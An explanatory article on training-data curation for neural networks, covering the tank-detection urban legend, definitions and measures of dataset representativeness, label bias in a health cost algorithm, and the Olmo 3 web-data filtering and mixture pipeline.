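# Choosing training data for neural networks: representativeness, hidden bias and the limits of assurance

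## How can training data mislead a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the answer "tank" or "no tank", through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic are called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Developers train the network by running it on many examples while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, so no programmer chooses the weights directly.

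A finished network's behavior depends heavily on the examples it was trained on, and developers treat choosing them as part of building the system. They call this work data curation, which means collecting, filtering, deduplicating, weighting and documenting the data. The aim is a network that works on its target population, meaning all the cases it will have to handle once in use. But developers can train it only on a sample, which reflects where, when and how somebody gathered it, including the camera or web crawler they used. For example, a classifier trained on one hospital's scans also learns the characteristics of that hospital's scanners, and a language model trained on web pages learns from the sort of people who write web pages.

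### Fitting a network to labelled examples

The simplest case is sorting photographs into two classes. Each training example is a pair: a photograph, stored as a grid of brightness values, and a label that a person has attached to it, say 1 for "tank" and 0 for "no tank". The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are noise. For each photograph the procedure compares the output with the label and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives a confident wrong answer. Over n photographs, training tries to lower the average:

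average loss = (1/n) × [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here x is a photograph, y its label, f(x) the network's output and L the loss on a single example. Calculus gives the direction to nudge each weight so that the average loss falls slightly. The procedure nudges all the weights, computes the loss again, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The same procedure trains large language models, except that the input is a stretch of text and the label is whatever comes next, so nobody has to write labels by hand.

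That formula contains pixels and labels but not the concept of a tank, so training can reinforce any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average loss.

### What a held-out test measures

A network with enough weights can bring its training loss to zero by memorising the right answer for each training photograph, which leaves it with nothing useful to output for a new one. Engineers knew long ago that training results overstate a system's accuracy for this reason. Harley, Kanal and Randall were working at the Philco-Ford Corporation on a machine to find military targets in aerial photographs. They warned in a 1968 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977), that performance on the samples used to design a system "considerably underestimates the probability of error".

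Developers usually check for memorising with a held-out test set. They set aside a random part of the collection before training and measure the network's accuracy on it afterwards. A network that has only memorised its training photographs will do no better than guessing on photographs it has never processed, so a high score is good evidence against memorising.

The score has a limited scope, though, because the held-out examples come from P, the process that produced the collection, with its particular places, days and cameras. Their average loss estimates the average loss on further examples from P, and a larger test set makes that estimate more precise. It estimates the loss on the target population, Q, only to the extent that P and Q are alike in the respects that affect the network's performance. The held-out examples provide no information about how alike they are, because every example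 was collected through P.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, discuss it separately from the test set, as a problem with its own types and corrections. It causes most of its harm through shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. As long as the network receives only data from the same distribution as its training data, the shortcut keeps working and nobody has reason to suspect a problem. When the data change, accuracy can collapse even though the network has not changed.

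### The tank story

Teachers of machine learning have illustrated this for decades with a story about the US Army. *Neural Network Follies* (Fraser, 1998) and *Detecting Tanks* (Kaufman, 2015) both give the common version. In it, the Army wanted a network that could find tanks hiding among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs of trees with tanks and 100 without. They trained the network on 50 of each and kept the other 100 to test whether it had merely memorised its answers. It classified all 100 correctly. The Pentagon then tried the network on new photographs, where it did no better than chance. Eventually somebody noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had been sorting the photographs by weather.

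Suppose for now that it happened exactly like that. The researchers did what the textbooks recommend, so we can follow the photographs through the procedure to see where the protection failed.

In all 200 photographs, the sky is cloudy if there is a tank and sunny if there isn't. A random split preserves this pattern in both the training and held-out halves. Two rules therefore bring the training loss to zero: "answer *tank* if there is a tank" and "answer *tank* if the sky is overcast". Since the loss is the same for both, the network learns whichever rule the training procedure reaches first, and the weather rule looks much easier. The overall brightness of a photograph is a single sum over its pixels, whereas a half-hidden tank can be anywhere in the frame and point in any direction. The weather rule also scores 100 out of 100 on the held-out photographs, because they follow the same pattern.

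The test did accomplish something. A network that guessed would get all 100 right about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so luck is out of the question, and so is pure memorising. What the test could not do was tell weather from tanks:

| Rule the network has fitted | 100 training photographs | 100 held-out photographs from the same shoots | New photographs, weather unrelated to tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised each training photograph | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
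| Overcast sky means tank | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Tank means tank | 100% | 100% | close to 100% |

(The figures are idealised, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.)

More photographs from the same shoots would not have helped, because two rules that agree on every photograph the shoots can yield will score the same however many are used. A few pictures of tanks in sunshine would have distinguished the rules. The Pentagon's photographs exposed the fault because they came from outside the original shoots and did not pair tanks with cloud. Developers call a test on independently gathered data external validation, whereas a held-out test uses examples set aside from the original data.

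### Where the story came from

The story is probably untrue. Kaufman looked for a source and found that even the early written versions call it a legend or possibly apocryphal. He reasoned that many people would have worked on such a project, yet none had come forward to set the record straight. He also distrusted the story because it lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts of the day. He found that one retelling had dropped the caveat. In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced the tale as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism being the neural-network approach to AI). In a book published the same year, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, told it in nearly the same words but left out "the legend of".

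The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many more versions of the tank story and found that almost every detail varies. The date moves between the 1960s, the 1980s and the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The network may have learned to detect clouds, shadows or the time of day instead of tanks, and when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told the story in 2011, it was a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. Chris Brew remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. When tellers cite a source at all, it is a fairly recent retelling such as Dreyfus's, and the citations go back no further.

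The oldest trace of the tank story is an objection from an audience member. In a 2013 email to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which a speaker showed how to train a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin objected that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day, so the net might only have learned to tell bright from dim. In the common version, the weather is reversed. Fredkin did not report that anyone ever checked. In Gwern's reconstruction, people who liked the objection passed it on, the possible flaw came to be described as an actual one, and later tellers added missing details, such as how the Army found out. Dreyfus then established one version by publishing it.

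Gwern guesses that the speaker was presenting the work of Kanal and Randall, whose 1964 paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs reports no such failure. By Kanal's account in 1991, the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, which may be why no rebuttal reached the public. Gwern also doubts that the system could have learned to rely on brightness. The photographs seem to have been taken from low altitude in similar lighting, and the team first reduced them to black-and-white outlines with a Laplacian, a filter that responds to differences between neighbouring points and so discards the overall light level. In their 1968 paper in Agrawala's collection, the team called for test samples independent of the design samples and for trials on real-world imagery. They also calculated that a machine must find 59 targets in a row before anyone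 can claim, with 95% confidence, that it finds 95% of them. Trials on a large and varied supply of real imagery might well have caught the failure in the story. Independent test samples alone would not have, since the photographs that the Army researchers held back were also independent of the design samples.

The link between Fredkin's question and this team is less certain than the rest. Fredkin remembered a random net in training, whereas Kanal and Randall calculated their weights by statistical methods and, with Harley, saw "little point" in iterative ones. Other teams were also working on target recognition. O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, found in declassified files that the US National Photographic Interpretation Center investigated the perceptron, an early neural network, from 1963 to 1966, and that a 1966 contract named several other target recognisers, one of them for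 the Army. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a report from the same period, lists "tanks-versus-background" experiments with an adaptive learning program. Gwern discounts other origins partly because other programmes should have left reports, and some evidently did. However, the weakness that the Center's staff noted in 1963, that these systems needed every image at a standard scale and orientation, differed from Fredkin's. Neither Gwern nor Kaufman found a report of the failure itself, which remains the best reason to disbelieve it. Even so, the legend persists in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, which carries *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* as a report on an incident named "Image Classification of Battle Tanks".

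A neural network trained today is unlikely to use overall brightness as a shortcut, because developers routinely standardise pixel values before training and add randomly brightened and darkened copies of each image. However, these steps only remove a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. Networks have been documented using similar shortcuts, such as an insect classifier that relied on the bubbles in the preserving alcohol, though Gwern thinks serious cases are uncommon in practice.

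### Memorising, shortcuts and missing cases

People who retell the story often draw the wrong lesson from it, because the network could have failed in more than one way, each needing a different remedy.

Memorising, which textbooks discuss as overfitting, is a fault in how the network has used its examples. A held-out test exposes it, and more examples or a smaller network will usually reduce it. Some versions of the tale have the network fail at this stage and attribute the failure to the weather. In Dennis Polis's 2012 version, quoted by Gwern, the network fails on "a different set of photos" straight after training. The weather can explain that failure only if the photos came from different shoots, which would make the test an external one. A network that had learned the weather would have passed a test on photos from the same shoots.

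When the same shortcut works in both the training and test data, the fault lies in how the data were collected. Suppose all the photographs of tanks were taken on one kind of day and all the photographs of empty forest on another. A network that learns to tell the days apart will generalise well to new photographs that follow the same pattern. Collecting the data differently can break the link between the label and the kind of day, for instance by photographing tanks and empty forest on the same days in random order.

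A dataset can also simply lack some kinds of case. In a version that a Reddit user posted in 2015, the Army got excellent results from image-recognition seekers for missiles in northern Germany and shockingly bad ones elsewhere, with tanks on desert ranges failing to register. A network could have a sound grasp of tanks among trees and still fail there, because it had never processed one against sand. (This teller blames a shortcut as well: other vehicles in the same forests set the seekers off.)

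Shortcuts and missing cases overlap, which is probably why people confuse them. The weather rule worked in the Army's photographs because two combinations were absent, tanks in sunshine and empty forest under cloud. But either fault can occur without the other. If the researchers had taken photographs in all weathers but only in summer, the sky would have been useless as a clue, and the network would have had to learn something about tanks. The held-out score would then have been accurate for summer, but it would not have measured performance in snow. Conversely, suppose that 95 of the 100 tank photographs were cloudy and 95 of the 100 forest photographs were sunny. All four combinations would be present, but the weather rule would still be right 95% of the time.

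## What does it mean to call a dataset representative or unbiased?

"Representative" has several meanings, and a dataset that satisfies one of them can violate another. When a network fails because of its training data, advice to use representative data is therefore ambiguous.

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how people used the phrase "representative sample", in everyday and in scientific writing, and found six meanings. (The online chapter *Statistics and language* counts nine across their whole series of papers.) They took the trouble because they thought the idea "closely related to basic notions of statistical inference". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, looked for the same meanings in 108 papers that introduced new datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in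 2021:

| Meaning | Applied to a set of chest X-rays | Papers, out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| General acclaim | The speaker vouches for the scans and gives no reason | 10 |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing about the patients influenced whose scans went in | 41 |
| Miniature | Each kind of patient has the same share of the set as of all patients | 15 |
| Typical or ideal case | Each scan is a good example of its diagnosis | 14 |
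| Coverage | Every relevant kind of patient appears | 66 |
| A sampling method, specified later | The word means whatever the methods section goes on to describe | 108 |

The counts add up to more than 108 because many papers used several meanings. Most of the 41 papers under "selective forces" mentioned such forces to admit that they were present. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also added two categories: artificial data built to imitate real data (18 papers) and no indication of what the data represented (two papers). They suspect that coverage was so much more common partly because the conference recommended a documentation template that gives geographic coverage as its example of representativeness.

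The ten cases of acclaim are the worrying ones. One team drew its questions from long Wikipedia passages and called them "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information", a claim that nobody could check.

### Measuring representativeness

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose replacing the older meanings with three measurable concepts. The first is reflection, or proportional representation, where the dataset has the same proportions as the target population. The second is coverage, where every relevant kind of case appears, in any proportion. The third is a set of representatives, where each chosen example stands for a group, as an average patient might. A developer can score a representative by its average distance from the other members of its group. This third concept suits summaries of data better than training sets, so the first two matter more here.

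To measure proportional representation, take one numerical attribute, such as age. Let F(x) be the share of the sample aged x or under, and G(x) the same share of the population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the widest gap between the two:

D = maximum over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1. It ignores how far apart the ages are, though. If everybody in the population is 40, a sample of 41-year-olds and a sample of 80-year-olds both score 1. The Wasserstein distance does take this into account. Picture the sample's distribution as a heap of earth that somebody has to shovel into the shape of the population's. The distance is the least work that will do it, counting both how much earth moves and how far:

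W(μ, ν) = [ minimum over π of ∫ d(x, y)ᵖ dπ(x, y) ]^(1/p)

Here μ and ν are the two distributions, d(x, y) is the distance between two cases, and π is a plan for where to move the earth. A larger power p gives long moves more weight. With p = 1, the result is one year for the 41-year-olds and 40 years for the 80-year-olds.

Developers often apply such measures to one attribute at a time, which can miss faults like the one in the tank story. Suppose that half of the scenes the Army cared about contained tanks and half were under cloud. The 200 photographs would have matched both proportions and scored 0 on each. Only comparing combinations of the two attributes would have shown that none of the photographs had tanks in sunshine. Some measures compare several attributes jointly, but they take a lot of computation on large datasets with many attributes.

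For coverage of a set of categories, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use Shannon entropy, where sᵢ is the share of the sample S in category i:

C(S) = −(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + … + sₖ log sₖ)

Entropy is 0 if every example belongs to one category, and it reaches its maximum, log k, when all k categories have equal shares. It needs a list of categories, which works for blood groups but not obviously for photographs. Geometric diversity needs no list. It treats each example as an arrow whose coordinates are the example's features, and measures the volume that the arrows span:

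G(S) = √det(DᵀD)

where D is a table with one column per example. For two arrows of length 1, this is the area of the parallelogram between them. The area is 1 if they stand at right angles and about 0.17 if only ten degrees separate them, so near-duplicates add almost nothing.

Neither coverage measure refers to the target population, so the absence of a category that nobody listed does not lower the entropy. Geometric diversity can only compare samples of the same size, and it falls to zero when there are more examples than features, so Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard had to use a substitute in their experiment. They cite earlier work in which choosing geometrically diverse images did not reliably improve the balance of men and women, because pictures of different people can have very similar features.

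### When proportions and coverage conflict

Imagine a population in which 95% of people belong to group A and 5% to group B. Some outcome, say a complication after surgery, happens to 10% of group A and 40% of group B. The overall rate is therefore 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%. A hospital can afford to collect 1,000 records and has to decide how to divide them:

| | Proportional sample | Equal sample |
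|---|---|---|
| Records from A and B | 950 and 50 | 500 and 500 |
| Expected complications | 95 + 20 = 115 | 50 + 200 = 250 |
| Overall rate, straight from the sample | 11.5% | 25% |
| Overall rate after reweighting | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 95% margin of error on the reweighted overall rate | ±1.9 points | ±2.5 points |
| 95% margin of error on B's rate | ±14 points | ±4 points |
| Wasserstein distance from the population (A and B one unit apart) | 0 | 0.45 |
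| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The proportional sample gets the overall rate right but only narrows B's rate to between 26% and 54%. The equal sample estimates B's rate much more precisely, but its raw overall rate is more than double the true one.

Reweighting corrects that figure. Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 method, which de Waal and Scholtus (2023) describe in *The Survey Statistician*, gives each unit a weight inversely proportional to its chance of being in the sample. If the population is 100,000 people, the equal sample includes one in 190 members of A and one in 10 members of B. Each A record then stands for 190 people and each B record for 10, which gives 50 × 190 + 200 × 10 = 11,500 complications, or 11.5%. The hospital has to know the true group sizes to do this, and the overall rate becomes slightly less precise. Reweighting also can't correct for a group with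 no records.

The same conflict affects training, because a network learns by lowering its average loss. If B supplies 5% of the examples, it has roughly 5% of the influence on that average, and a classifier could be wrong about every member of B and still be 95% accurate. If the groups are the same size and the examples aren't reweighted, B has half the influence. But a network that cannot distinguish the groups will then estimate everyone's risk at about 25%, which is far too high for most of the patients it will be used on.

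Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested this trade-off on US census records, predicting the incomes of 195,665 Californians from attributes such as age, education and hours worked. They drew two samples of equal size from the training data. The proportional sample matched the data on age, sex and race, while the coverage sample favoured people who were unlike their nearest neighbours in the data. On other Californians, the proportional sample gave almost the same error as the full training data, and the coverage sample's error was about 5% higher. However, the coverage sample reduced the disparity between predictions for White and Native American people, who made up 62.2% and 0.9% of the data. It also did better on average in 41 of 50 other places (the remaining states and Puerto Rico), presumably because some kinds of people rare in California are common elsewhere.

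The proportional sample was better for a model that would be used only in California and judged by its users on average error, while the sample chosen for coverage was better for one that would be used elsewhere or had to work for small groups. The models here were simple linear regressions. The trade-off might be smaller for a neural network, which can fit different groups separately.

The researchers chose a second coverage sample for geometric diversity. It had the highest racial entropy of any sample but narrowed the disparity less than the first coverage sample did. A better coverage score therefore does not guarantee a fairer model.

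### Sampling, measurement and label bias

All of this concerns which cases are in the dataset. A dataset can contain the right cases and still be biased, because the information attached to them can be wrong.

A dataset has sampling bias when it contains the wrong cases. *Datasets*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes TIMIT, an influential collection of recorded speech from the late 1980s. Its 630 speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments. Seventy per cent were men, 578 were White, 26 were Black and two were American Indian. The creators also recorded some people with foreign accents but left them off the published disc. A developer who wanted a speech recogniser for all Americans could correct much of this bias by recording more people.

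Recording more people in the same way doesn't fix measurement bias, because it repeats the error. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, vary in accuracy across racial groups because of differences in skin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* uses them as an example of a device that can put a systematic racial error into medical records. The readings in such a dataset would still be wrong even if its patients matched the population in every proportion.

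Label bias is error in the answer that the model learns to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) discusses courts that want to know who will commit another crime. Developers have records of arrests, not of crimes, so they train on arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there, and may be less likely to offend again. But heavy policing also makes another arrest more likely. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests and can worsen its predictions of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this for a feature that, after accounting for the model's other inputs, is associated in opposite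 directions with the label and the true outcome. They illustrated the criminal case with simulated offences because nobody has a full record of real ones.

### The health algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known case of label bias comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and because places are expensive, they use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, and the scores that one widely used algorithm had given them. The algorithm automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients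 also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's health care costs for the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to getting care, such as transport, work and child care, and to lower trust in doctors and worse treatment by them. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. In the researchers' simulation, removing the gap in health at the 97th percentile would have raised the Black share of the automatically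 selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No resampling would have fixed this. If the developers had gathered records from ten times as many Black patients, or weighted the two groups equally, Black patients would still have had lower costs for the same illnesses, and the model would only have learned to predict those costs more accurately.

Changing the label did help. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients, each with a different label. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The figure was 21.0% for avoidable costs, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the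 manufacturer kept the sample and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, examined the same problem in a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients. Its remedy was again to choose a better outcome to predict, because balancing the sample did not change the labels.

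The developers had reasons for choosing to predict cost. The programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Someone who checked only whether the data were accurate and the patients typical would have found little wrong.

### Accurate records of an unjust world

The hospital's figures were correct records of spending. They counted as biased only because the developers used them as a measure of illness. In other cases, people object to the result even though the data are correct and the label is exactly the quantity the user wants.

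Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, take an example from a history of American life insurance. In the 1880s, insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as White customers for two-thirds of the standard benefit. They cited the 1870 census and other data showing higher death rates among African Americans, and argued that these rates would always be higher. A better sample would not have countered this argument, and neither would a better label, because the insurers needed to predict deaths and the data already recorded them.

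Activists, who won laws against the practice in a number of northern states from 1884 onwards, replied that slavery had ended, so death rates from its aftermath might not hold in future. That is a claim about distribution shift, which later data could settle. They also argued that equal treatment was a right whatever the death rates turned out to be, which is not a question data can answer. A developer who agrees that equal treatment is a right has to change what the system does with its predictions or deliberately choose data whose proportions differ from the world's. SynthBio, a set of artificial biographies in Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's survey, is an example of the second approach, as it was designed to be more balanced by gender and nationality than the real biographies it was based on.

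### Unbiased for whom, and for what?

Calling a dataset "unbiased" is close to meaningless unless the speaker names the population it is meant to represent. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote a team at Tufts University who wrote that the volunteers in their brain-imaging dataset broadly reflected the university's students in age, race and gender. The team also warned that these volunteers were too young, and too often White or Asian, to represent people in general.

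Whether a dataset is representative also depends on what it is used for, since the hospital's records were a sound basis for forecasting bills and a poor one for finding the sick. It depends on the chosen attributes too, because no sample can match its population on all of them. Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who championed sampling in the 1890s, compared a good sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one, however it is cut. Chasalow and Levy reply that this is impossible because nobody can check every attribute, let alone every combination. They recall a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which the only congress that fully represents the world is the world itself. In practice, researchers who tried to balance the people pictured in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, could do so for only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and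 gender left too few images.

Statisticians use "unbiased" precisely, to describe a procedure whose estimates are right on average over many samples. Jerzy Neyman, who laid much of the groundwork for modern sampling in 1934, saw difficulties in defining a representative sample and defined a representative method instead. But a developer trains on one dataset, and even a sound procedure can by chance produce a dataset that differs greatly from the population.

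Somebody could check a claim such as "For detecting pneumonia, these scans match the adults X-rayed at our four hospitals last year in age, sex and type of scanner." This is much more modest than calling the data "unbiased". A rule that only requires representative data leaves the reader to decide the task, the population and the characteristics that should match.

### What population does a language model serve?

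Regulators expect engineers who certify aircraft and trains to define the population a dataset should represent, so these engineers have thought hard about how to do it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, argues that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. It recommends that developers write down the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, and restrict its use where those conditions are not fully known. According to the paper, this is feasible for mammograms, which all show the same part of the body under controlled conditions, but futile for a camera filming open scenes unless the developers severely restrict the conditions.

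The target population is even harder to define for a general-purpose language model. It might be everything people have ever written, or everything on the public web, where prolific writers count for more. It might also be the world's people, each with an equal voice. The requests that users will send come closest to the ordinary definition, which is all the cases the model will have to handle. But those requests don't exist yet when developers collect the data, and they will change as people find new uses for the model. Most of the training text also doesn't consist of requests.

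The same data can be representative under one of these candidates and unrepresentative under another. A mostly English collection is unrepresentative of the world's people, yet it might match the requests to a product that sells mainly in the United States. There is also no agreed list of attributes to compare, since documents lack the standard attributes, such as age and sex, that are used to compare groups of people. The question is manageable only for a narrower use, such as summarising discharge letters for a particular group of hospitals, where somebody can collect a sample of the real cases and compare the dataset with it.

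Chasalow and Levy would add that choosing the population is partly a political act. "Representative" describes members of parliament as well as samples, and they argue that the word gets authority from both senses. In the 1930s and 1940s, George Gallup promoted opinion polls as scientific and as a way to give ordinary people a voice in democracy. Yet polling had close ties to market research and served businesses, newspapers and political parties. Early Gallup polls also included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and poorer people. According to one historian, this was partly because they did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter. A company that called its training text representative of humanity would be making both a statistical and a political claim. People might reasonably ask who had decided whose writing counted, and whether the people in the data would benefit from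 it. Some would rather be left out, because good data about a group also make the group easier to monitor.

Making a dataset resemble the population is not always the right aim, either. Chasalow and Levy describe how the US Department of Agriculture, from the 1860s, relied on volunteer farmers to report on the crops in their districts. The department valued these farmers for their judgement, so it deliberately used people who were unlike their neighbours. After problems with accuracy in the 1920s, it asked farmers to report only on their own farms, so it then mattered whether they were typical. Developers of language models face a similar choice between text that resembles what people write and text that the developers consider good.

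## How do developers choose training data, and what do their filters leave out?

For a long time, machine-learning researchers mostly took their data as given. A field settled on a dataset, and teams competed to build the best model for it. Developers of large language models now design the data too, and test changes to it as they would test changes to the model, by training a model and measuring the result. The gains can be large. In NanoChat, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, one change of training corpus cut the training time by about 27%, more than most changes to the model's architecture did (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026, *AutoData*).

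Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe the choice of data as an experiment. Let a be one choice, such as 75% web pages and 25% computer code, and let Y(a) be the performance of a model trained on it. The developer wants to know

E[Y(a) − Y(a′)]

which is the expected gain from choosing a over some alternative a′. To measure it directly, somebody would have to train a full-size model on each. That is too expensive to do for every candidate, so developers fall back on rules of thumb and small experiments.

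### From web crawl to clean text

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has published its data, code and reasoning for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe every step. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software extracted the readable text from each page's code, and several rounds of removal followed:

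| Step | What it removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language detection | Spam and adult sites; pages that were very short, very long, repetitive or full of symbols; pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies with small differences, such as a new header | 9.8 billion |
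| Passage deduplication | Extra copies of passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |

To find near-duplicates, the team compared documents by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of short text sequences in two documents, and J is the share of all their sequences that they have in common. Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion documents is infeasible, so the software computes a short fingerprint for each document. Similar documents tend to have matching fingerprints, and the software calculates J only within the groups that match. The team kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-duplicates.

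Deduplication changes the proportions of a dataset. A press release that appeared on 1,000 websites now counts once, so the data represents the web's pages less closely but may better represent the people who write them. The team deduplicated for practical reasons, since earlier research had found that models learn more efficiently from deduplicated text and that repeating a document more than a handful of times adds little.

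The team processed 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites, in a similar way and kept 108 million. They also removed private information, and for this they had to consider the type of document, because a conference paper and a bank statement can both contain somebody's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. They classified the documents with two language models, then used a set of rules to choose which ones to drop.

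### How a quality filter is trained

Simple rules can catch a page full of symbols but can't distinguish a clear explanation from a rambling one. Developers therefore train a quality filter, a model that scores documents to help them decide which to include in the training set.

Developers train the filter on examples of "good" text and ordinary text, just as the researchers in the tank story trained their network on two kinds of photograph. For Olmo 3, the good examples came from four collections: answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, instructions with model answers, and two sets of conversations with chatbots. The ordinary examples were 30 gigabytes of web text that had already had some basic cleaning.

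The filter has to score billions of pages, so it must be cheap to run. The one for Olmo 3 uses fastText, a method that represents each word by a short list of numbers and averages these lists over the whole document. If v is that average, the score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

where training has set the weights w and b. The result lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the document's resemblance to the good examples.

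The people who pick the good examples define quality implicitly, without having to state a definition, and different examples would produce a different filter. With these four collections, a page probably scores well if it reads like an answer to a question. Because the score is based on wording alone, a false page can score as well as a true one if it is equally fluent.

The Olmo team used another small classifier to sort the pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology, and then divided each topic into 20 bands by quality score. This gave them 480 groups of pages that they could include, leave out or repeat, instead of simply keeping every page above a quality threshold.

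### Choosing a mixture with small models

The team next had to choose the data mixture, meaning the proportions in which to sample the different sources and topics. To explore the options, they trained many tiny models, each with 30 million weights, on different random mixtures. Each model trained on 3 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). As a rule of thumb, the team trained five times as many models as there were categories, or about 120 models for 24 topics.

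A model this small gets most benchmark questions wrong, so its accuracy contains little information. The team instead measured how much probability it gave to the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

Lower is better, and the number can improve long before the model starts answering correctly. For each benchmark task, the team fitted a formula that predicts this number from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average over all m tasks:

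minimise (1/m) × [ B₁(p) + … + Bₘ(p) ], subject to pᵢT ≤ kNᵢ for every category i

Here p is the mixture, pᵢ the share of category i, and Bⱼ(p) the prediction for task j. T is the total budget of about 6 trillion tokens, and Nᵢ is the number of tokens available in category i. The constraint rules out mixtures that repeat any category more than k times, with k between about 4 and 7.

The mixture that came out of this process, together with some choices made by hand, differs a good deal from the supply:

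| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of training | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with mathematical notation | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
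| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Among the web pages, the search greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. The team tested the new web mixture against the natural proportions on larger models, with a billion weights. The new mixture improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte. Results got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, but by no more than 0.035 bits per byte on any of them.

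At this stage, the team used quality scores to decide which pages to repeat within each topic and which to drop, repeating the best-scoring and dropping the worst-scoring. In one example they give, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include each page in the top 5% seven times.

### Three stages of training

The 7-billion-weight model was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of this mixture, and the larger model on 5.5 trillion. This first stage, pretraining, used over 90% of the computing power spent on the base models. Two shorter stages followed.

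The second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. It included high-scoring web pages, code, mathematics problems, questions with answers, and worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. More than half was synthetic text, most of it written by other AI models. To test a candidate dataset, the team mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web pages, trained a model on the mixture, and usually compared that model with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web pages. For mathematics alone, they evaluated 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five.

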